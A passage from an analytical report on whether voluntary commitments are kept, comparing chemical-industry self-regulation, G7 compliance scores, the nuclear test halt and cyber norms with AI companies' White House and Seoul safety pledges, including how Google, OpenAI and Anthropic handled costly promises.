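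The same two economists found a much better record on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Comparing members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

One possible reason for the difference is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. An accident at one company also harms other chemical companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its programme. Members therefore had a common interest in preventing accidents, which made the safety part of the promise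 closer to a coordination problem.

### Whether outside audits helped

From 2005 Responsible Care required its members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. A 2013 draft of that paper, which Berliner and Prakash cited, had found that members began to pollute less than non-members after certification became mandatory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no measurable change in accidents.

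This may be because the code, when King and Lenox studied it, listed practices for companies to adopt but did not specify how far emissions had to fall. An auditor checking compliance with such a code could approve a plant whose emissions had not changed. A similar problem would arise if an auditor confirmed that an AI developer had followed its own safety framework, but the framework allowed it to release almost anything.

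The industry reports continued progress. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 14% reduction in greenhouse gas intensity since 2017. These figures come without a comparison to companies outside the programme, so they cannot show whether membership made a difference. Greenhouse gas intensity can also fall while total emissions rise, if production grows quickly enough.

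Some voluntary programmes have done better. Berliner and Prakash cite research finding that companies that joined a US government programme on toxic pollutants cut their emissions more than those that did not. US plants that adopted ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, complied better with clean-air law, but a British study of the standard found no improvement in compliance with regulations.

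King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. One detailed study had judged the institute highly successful. Few companies were involved, regulation limited the competition between them, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored the institute. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a reactor to shut down. AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely.

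### Scoring the promises of the G7 and G20

The G7 is an informal group of seven wealthy democracies and the European Union. Its summit communiqués are not legally binding. Since 1996, researchers and students at the University of Toronto have published yearly reports on how well members keep the promises in them. They select some of the promises and give each member a score of +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. They convert the average to a percentage, so that +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

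The latest assessment, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026), covers 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. It gives an average compliance score of 80%. The European Union scored highest, at 95%, and Japan lowest, at 65%. The United States scored 73%. The final averages for the previous four summits were between 90% and 96%.

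Members fully kept about two thirds of their promises, although their average score was 80%. Eight members were each scored on 20 commitments, and of the 160 scores, 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for non-compliance. The average is higher than two thirds because partial compliance counts as half, so a group that only partly kept every promise would still score 50%.

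The highest scores went mostly to broad promises, such as promoting investment in quantum technology, on which every member received full marks. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria that a market would have to meet. No member fully complied. The United States received three of the nine scores for non-compliance, on peace in the Middle East, pressure on Russia and support for countries in debt.

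AI commitments have scored well, although the published averages cover different sets of promises.

| Commitments | Number assessed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, all summits | Not stated | 78% |
| AI, 2018 to 2023 | 4 | 92% |
| AI and equal opportunity at work, 2024 | 1 | 94% |
| AI for small businesses and for energy, 2025 | 2 | 88% each |
| All digital subjects, 2025 | 6 | 91% |
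| All digital subjects since 1975 | 22 | 74% |

The first two averages come from *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025). A later article, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), gives the G7's compliance on AI and quantum technology as 74%, and 91% for the 2025 promises, with the United States at 84%. The 74% may not contradict the 92%, because *G7 France*, a collection of articles for the 2026 summit, gives the same 74% as the average for 22 commitments on digital subjects in general. The 91% matches the figure for the six digital commitments in the final report on Kananaskis, only two of which are specifically about AI.

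The individual AI scores therefore rest on seven commitments, none of which required anyone to restrict an AI system. In 2019 leaders promised to "continue to explore ways" to advance their work on AI, and members scored 100%. In 2023 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group by the end of the year, and members again scored 100%. The lowest score, 75%, was for a 2018 promise to retrain workers.

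The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) shows how members earn such scores. Leaders had promised to try to make AI serve inclusion and equal opportunity in employment. A member received full marks for at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change jobs or setting up a retraining programme. It did not have to show that the actions helped anyone find work, or that it took them because of the summit. All members except France received full marks. The score measures activity that fits the promise, and governments might have done much of it anyway.

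The promises have also shifted away from risk. Kirton counted 24 AI commitments at the 2018 summit, 21 of which dealt with risks. The 2025 statement on AI contained 47, but only eight recognised any risk, and most were about getting businesses and public services to adopt the technology. Governments already wanted that, so these commitments are mostly shallow. The scores give little indication of what the same governments would do if a promise required them to slow down a leading developer.

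The G20, which also includes China, India and Russia, has more members with conflicting interests. Its members' average compliance over the years has been about 70%. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) assesses a pledge to "work together" to share the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Almost any international meeting on AI could count towards it.

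### The halt to nuclear test explosions

The halt in nuclear testing is the best example of powerful states keeping a voluntary promise on security. The five permanent members of the Security Council carried out the great majority of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Each then announced that it would stop testing.

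A treaty banning all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in September 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. The halt in testing has some legal support, because a state that has signed a treaty generally must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. But the treaty's ban and its on-site inspection system are not in force.

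The promise not to test became easier to keep as technology improved. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992, and it now maintains its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. A general return to testing would probably help its rivals more than the United States. China had tested only 45 times when it stopped, so it gave up more. It has since expanded its arsenal without announcing another test, which suggests that the halt requires at least some countries to show more restraint than they otherwise would.

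A large breach of the halt in nuclear testing would be obvious. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including a very small one in 2006. Each state also expects the others to respond to a breach. In February 2023 President Putin said that Russia would test if the United States did. A state that broke the halt would gain at most a short lead before its rivals began testing too.

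Voluntary halts to nuclear testing have failed before. France stopped testing in 1992, but President Chirac resumed in 1995 with six tests in the Pacific. He said France needed them to guarantee the reliability of its weapons and to develop simulations that could replace testing. The tests led to protests and boycotts of French goods, and France ended the series earlier than planned.

The current halt has come under more strain since 2025. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November President Putin told officials to prepare proposals on a possible return to testing. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denied. The treaty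 organisation said its sensors had recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged explosion, but that it could not determine their cause from the data.

American officials have also suspected Russia of very small tests since at least 2019, which Russia denies. The accusations are hard to settle because the sensors cannot reliably identify explosions far smaller than a normal weapons test, and inspectors cannot visit the sites. As of early 2026, none of the five had announced a nuclear explosion since 1996. This is strong evidence that they stopped large tests, but weaker evidence that they stopped all tests.

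It is also hard to say how much the promise itself achieved. The Cold War was ending, the main nuclear powers had already learned a great deal from testing, and the public disliked the tests. These conditions might have produced a long pause without any declaration. The declarations probably helped each state believe that the others would not resume testing, which matters when each would resume if another did.

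### The 2015 norms for cyberspace

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support operations that violate international law and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the experts' report.

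On the same day, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and others. The charges also covered NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and disabled computers at hospitals, ports and factories in many countries. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Western governments also blamed Russia for disrupting the Viasat satellite network about an hour before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia has denied responsibility for these attacks.

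Permanent members other than Russia also face accusations. In February 2024 the United States and several allies said that hackers working for China had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks, apparently so they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied this. Even if the accusation is right, it is debatable whether preparing an attack breaches a norm against causing damage. In January 2026 President Trump suggested that the United States had used its "expertise" to turn off the lights in Caracas during the operation to capture Venezuela's president, but he did not say whether this meant a cyberattack.

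A list of incidents, like Zunes's list of violated resolutions, can't give a rate of compliance, because nobody records the attacks that governments decided against. Undiscovered operations would also make true compliance lower than the known incidents suggest. The phrase "contrary to international law" also lets a government argue that a particular operation was lawful, especially during a war.

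A narrower promise may have worked for a time. In September 2015, while the United States was considering sanctions on Chinese companies, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its own businesses. Security researchers recorded a sharp fall in intrusions by groups based in China, but it had begun in 2014, more than a year before the agreement. The threat of sanctions and an ongoing reorganisation of China's military may have contributed to the fall. By late 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken its promise.

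### Why some promises lasted longer than others

The test halt and the cyberspace norms involve the same five states, and in both cases those states accepted limits on their own security forces without a treaty in force. But the incentives differ. A nuclear test is useful mainly for developing weapons and has partial substitutes, whereas a cyberattack can be immediately useful in a conflict. Seismic sensors can detect and locate a large explosion within minutes, but American prosecutors took nearly five years to bring charges over the first Ukrainian blackout. A state that resumed nuclear testing would expect its rivals to do the same. Retaliation for a cyberattack is less predictable, and states already attack one another's networks so often that one more breach changes little.

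| Promise | Burden of compliance | Visibility of a breach | Likely response | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Compact | Low for policies, high for conduct | Low for much conduct | Criticism; removal only for not reporting | Improvement on cheap measures only |
| Responsible Care | High for emissions, partly repaid for safety | High | Gentle pressure from the association | Fewer accidents, no faster cuts in pollution |
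| G7 promises on AI | Low | High | Criticism | Mostly kept |
| Nuclear test halt | Low to moderate | High for large tests, low for tiny ones | Rivals resume testing | No announced tests since 1996 |
| Cyberspace norms | High during conflict | Damage visible, responsibility disputed | Charges and sanctions, often years later | Repeated breaches alleged |

Visibility alone does not seem to be enough. American chemical plants had to publish their emissions, yet members of Responsible Care did not reduce theirs faster than other companies. Outside audits made no measurable difference either. If a state broke the test halt, the violation would be visible and the response would hurt that state, as the enforcement view recommends. This requires no formal penalties, because the other states would resume testing for their own reasons.

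The promises that parties kept also demanded little of them, which makes these cases less encouraging for AI pledges than they first appear. Members of the Global Compact wrote policies, and G7 governments funded training schemes that they probably wanted anyway. The test halt is harder to explain this way, although the United States could preserve its arsenal by other means. Because the least demanding promises were often also the easiest to check, there are too few cases to separate the effect of low demands from that of visibility or reciprocity.

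A promise to withhold a dangerous AI model is like the nuclear test halt in that rivals can see a public release almost immediately and may respond by releasing their own models. But a nuclear power that waits for a rival to test first still has a working arsenal, while a developer that waits may lose customers it cannot win back. Rivals also cannot easily see whether a developer skipped a safety test or is using an unreleased model inside the company.

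## Studies that score AI companies against their pledges

Outsiders cannot watch an AI company test its models or guard them against theft, so researchers judge whether it keeps its promises mostly from what it publishes. This limits what any score can show.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their abilities and limits. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The commitments stayed in place after President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

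In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

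The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53.3%. The abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 54%, and that of the longer version gives 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
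|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

The overall average depends on the weighting, and would fall to 49% if each commitment counted equally regardless of how many indicators it has. The score for marking AI-made content is also inflated, because Wang and colleagues automatically gave all four points to the eight of the sixteen companies that made no models that produce sound or images. Palantir, a data-analysis company, got another three points for protecting model weights because it did not appear to build leading models. Without these 35 automatic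 points, the companies earned 221 of the remaining 445, or 50%.

### One commitment from wording to score

A model's weights are the numbers a developer produces by training it, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, and Wang and colleagues drew three indicators from the text: whether the company keeps the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", has a "robust insider threat detection program", and limits access to "those whose job function requires it".

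| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Ten other companies | No | No | No | 0% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |

Anthropic earned its first two points because its published policy describes security controls for weights and mentions an insider risk programme. It did not earn the third because the policy describes tools for managing access but does not specify that they restrict access to weights.

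Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% for this commitment in their abstract and introduction, with eleven companies at zero, but 23% in their tables, with ten at zero. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which scores zero in the first version and full marks in the second. Leaving Palantir out makes more sense, and gives an average of 18%, with ten of the fifteen remaining companies at zero.

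### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document they considered sufficient. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point because it did not show that the exercises covered misuse, harm to society and national security. It also sells services that detect insider threats but does not make clear whether it uses them to protect its own AI systems. A company may have good reason to keep such details secret, since they could help a thief.

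Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for 40 of the 224 zeros. If companies had done what was required in the other 184 cases without disclosing it, the average would rise from 53% to 92%. That assumption is far too generous, but it shows how much the result depends on scoring undisclosed actions as zero.

Some zeros may also be for models that the pledge did not cover. The first seven companies made promises only about future models more powerful overall than any yet released, and the September group made them about models more powerful than their own best at the time. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model at the end of 2024, and for smaller developers that model may have fallen outside the pledge.

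A point can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. All sixteen companies earned a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards because each had joined the same government-run consortium.

The results on public reporting are the most informative, because a company that stayed silent broke its pledge. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only five published the safety evaluations that Wang and colleagues were looking for, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. The safety indicator was fairly strict, so Nvidia got no point for publishing safety results that did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Even so, companies kept the commercially useful part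 of this promise more often than the part that could embarrass them.

### Why a high score does not show an effect

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and scored each one once, after it signed. Their search covered documents from the beginning of 2023, so companies could earn points for practices that predated the pledge. OpenAI, for instance, got credit for a program that pays outsiders who report flaws, which it had announced in April 2023, three months before it signed.

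The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven already behaved more in line with the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because membership could earn a company two of the 30 points.

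To measure a pledge's effect, researchers would need to know how companies behaved before they signed and how similar companies changed without signing, as Berliner and Prakash did for the Global Compact. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues recommend the simpler step of having each company report, after about six months, what it has done and what it would not have done without the pledge.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

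The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because they require a specific document, a safety framework, by the Paris summit of February 2025. Companies that already had a framework did not need to publish another, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The law firm Freshfields notes that details of each company's risk thresholds were due by the same date.

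The eight commitments also include several promises without a deadline. Companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They promised to give internal oversight enough staff and money, and to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments.

Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by February 2025, when the UK and Republic of Korea governments last updated the list. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks what the companies have published. Its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, stood as follows in December 2025.

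| Status | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for severe risks published | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document published | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The eight also include IBM and Samsung, because they did not accept IBM's summary of its existing rules for AI or the safety framework Samsung published for AI that runs on its devices.

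METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counts twelve published frameworks. So in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 60% of signatories had published one, or 70% if IBM and Samsung count. This fits the managerial and enforcement views, which both predict that most companies would keep such an easy promise. But several failed to keep it, even though anyone could see that they had failed. Some of them, such as Inflection AI, may no longer build frontier models, but that does not excuse Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai), which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes among nine leading developers. According to the institute, Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one.

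Three of the twelve, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had already published a framework before the Seoul summit, so the pledge could have produced at most nine new ones. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers that did not sign, have published none, but neither have the three Chinese companies that did sign. The lack of frameworks at Alibaba and DeepSeek may therefore have more to do with how Chinese companies deal with regulators and the public than with their not signing.

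Chinese companies may be testing models without publishing the results. China requires providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment before release, although the rules mainly concern content. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

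California has required large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026. If such a company first published its framework after the law took effect, that is weak evidence that it keeps voluntary promises, because it may simply be obeying the law.

### How much the frameworks promise

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. Lily Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, therefore examined the content of all twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores them on 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. One criterion is whether a company states the greatest risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological attack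 or an amount of damage from a cyberattack.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
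| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues judged only what each framework contains, against a deliberately high standard set by industries with decades of experience, so the low scores do not mean that companies broke their promises. A company would score badly if its safety work was careful but undocumented, and well if it published an excellent framework and then ignored it. In the terms Downs and colleagues used for treaties, the scores are closer to a measure of depth than of compliance, although they also reward clear and complete writing.

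Stelling and colleagues found that many of the frameworks are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Suppose one company writes that it will withhold any model that completes more than 30% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and another writes that it may consider a pause if the risk becomes severe. If each then releases a model that completes 40%, the first has broken its promise, but the second can reply that it considered a pause or that it did not think the risk was severe.

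All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, although the Seoul text asked them to define when a risk becomes intolerable. Several measure risk partly against what competitors have released, so their standards could fall together without any of them breaking its own rules. The frameworks often leave unclear who could stop a release. Seven of the twelve contain nothing on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk is zero.

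The scores on governance give some support to the enforcement view, whereas both theories of compliance predicted vague thresholds. A company can name the person who can halt a release or set up an internal audit without any new science, and at least one competitor has usually written a stronger provision already. Yet governance is the area where the typical framework falls furthest short of the best provisions combined. Inexperience may explain part of this gap, since most of the frameworks were less than two years old.

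The Californian law could even encourage vagueness, because a company that writes precise rules gives the state more to enforce. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear.

SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection and publish the reasons for every score, so others can check whether the scoring was too generous. The study also predates Anthropic's major revision of its policy in February 2026.

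### Where the scorers disagree

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence from before 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

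The institute's overall grade is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises. Adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of ten indicators in one of the six areas, so it would make up less than 2% of the overall grade if every indicator in that area counted equally, though the experts could choose their own weights. The experts also judged conduct that companies had never promised to change, such as military work. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

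| Company | White House commitments | SaferAI on frameworks | Institute on frameworks | Institute overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F |

The scorers agree that Anthropic and OpenAI do better than the other companies, but they disagree about Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google because its framework describes more concretely how a disaster might happen. A one-point lead means little, though, when scorers have to judge whether a passage is "partially" or "moderately" adequate. AI Lab Watch, an independent website that rates developers, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it also considered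 evidence such as safety research.

The Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai a D− for its safety framework, although the company has not published one, because the experts took Chinese regulation into account. DeepSeek, which is under the same national rules and also has no framework, got an F. Z.ai's D− does not show that it partly kept its Seoul promise.

The grades also don't always reflect changes in what companies promise. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. They still took the top four places, and Meta's overall grade rose from a D to a D+.

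## What AI companies did when a pledge became costly

A company can escape a burdensome pledge by breaking it or by rewriting it first. Outsiders can detect a breach by comparing the company's conduct with its promise, but they can't prevent a rewrite, after which the old promise no longer applies. Google's release of a model without a safety report in 2025 looks like a breach, though the company denies it. OpenAI and Anthropic instead changed their safety frameworks to account for less careful competitors.

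### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the results of safety evaluations. On 25 March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without such a report. The pledge covered only models more powerful than any yet released, but Google's advertising suggests this one qualified. According to Fortune (2025), Google called it the most capable Gemini model so far and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

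Google first said that it had not published a model card, the usual name for a short safety report, because it considered the model "experimental". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, records that Google's head of product for Gemini gave this explanation to TechCrunch on 3 April. However, anyone could already use the model for free, and the White House pledge made no exception for experimental models that were open to the public.

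Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the card's information on safety evaluations "meager". It also reported that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In a version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) updated on 9 May, Google promised to publish a detailed technical report after the 2.5 models became generally available. Google published the report in June, nearly three months after the public began using the model.

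Google also confirmed that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, only after releasing it on 25 March. The institute's findings therefore could not have influenced the decision to release it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of a breach of trust. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the institute and other outsiders had tested the model, but it did not answer the complaint about timing.

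The White House pledge set no deadline for the reports, so Google can argue that it complied late. That is a weak defence, because people need a safety report most when they start using a model. Writing the report took little effort. Delaying a leading model until the report was ready would have been a bigger sacrifice, and Google chose not to do that. Slow paperwork may have contributed to the delay, but the company knew about the pledge and controlled the launch date.

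### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised on 15 April 2025, covers severe risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches a "High" level of capability in one of them, OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. The revision added an exception. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first meet four conditions:

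- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level

OpenAI was preparing for competition that might make its safeguards expensive. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this clause and on the company's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

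A reasonable argument for the exception is that if anyone can already use a dangerous system, withholding a second one with better safeguards may protect few people. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, including the hardest to assess, whether its own release would add to the overall risk. The last condition sets a minimum, but the least careful competitor determines how low it is.

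The clause changed OpenAI's promise by making its safeguards depend partly on its rivals' conduct, as the enforcement view of treaties predicts for commitments without penalties. Adding the clause did not break a promise, and OpenAI would have to announce any use of it, so outsiders would at least know.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from a leading developer. It required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it restated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

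The third edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, replaced that commitment. The main changes were as follows.

| | Provision |
|---|---|
| Dropped | The promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers do, and to stop training or deployment if it cannot |
| Dropped | Fixed lists of the safeguards that more capable future models would need |
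| Kept | Existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic must maintain or improve |
| Kept | An officer responsible for the policy, and a channel for staff to report violations |
| Added | A report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models |
| Added | A published list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments" |
| Added | Outside review of a risk report that covers highly capable models and omits important information |
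| Added | Promises to delay that depend on the position of competitors |

The new promises to delay apply in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. Anthropic currently defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

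Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is also when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. The company's promise to wait therefore still applies mainly when waiting is easier.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. It said that its researchers often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that governments had moved slowly and now put more emphasis on competitiveness. It also said that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, citing research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the future safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. An executive gave the commercial reason more bluntly, telling TIME, in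 a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the leading developers, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He also noted that it had previously changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

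In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that hold a model's weights. Eight days later it applied that standard to its newest model as a precaution. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, four of them after the February rewrite. Some updates may correct mistakes or add requirements, but frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to rely on any one promise.

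Anthropic followed its own rules. Its board approved the change, and the company published the new text and a record of the differences. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, because their promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks contains no exception for competition. Anthropic could answer that the commitments let a company change its approach if it explains why, but on that reading any signatory could drop the promise once it became a constraint.

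### Safeguards and delays the companies accepted

The same policy also provides evidence that a company will do costly things because it promised to. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with its Claude Opus 4 model, including software that screens requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was not certain that the model had passed the threshold that required them. It could have used that uncertainty to justify waiting, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong. The company says its staff developed the safeguards faster because the policy required them for launch.

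This fits the managerial view that an organisation may follow its own rules without calculating each time whether it benefits. The sacrifice was limited, though. Anthropic called it "reasonable" and still released the model. It had also just made the security part of the standard easier to meet.

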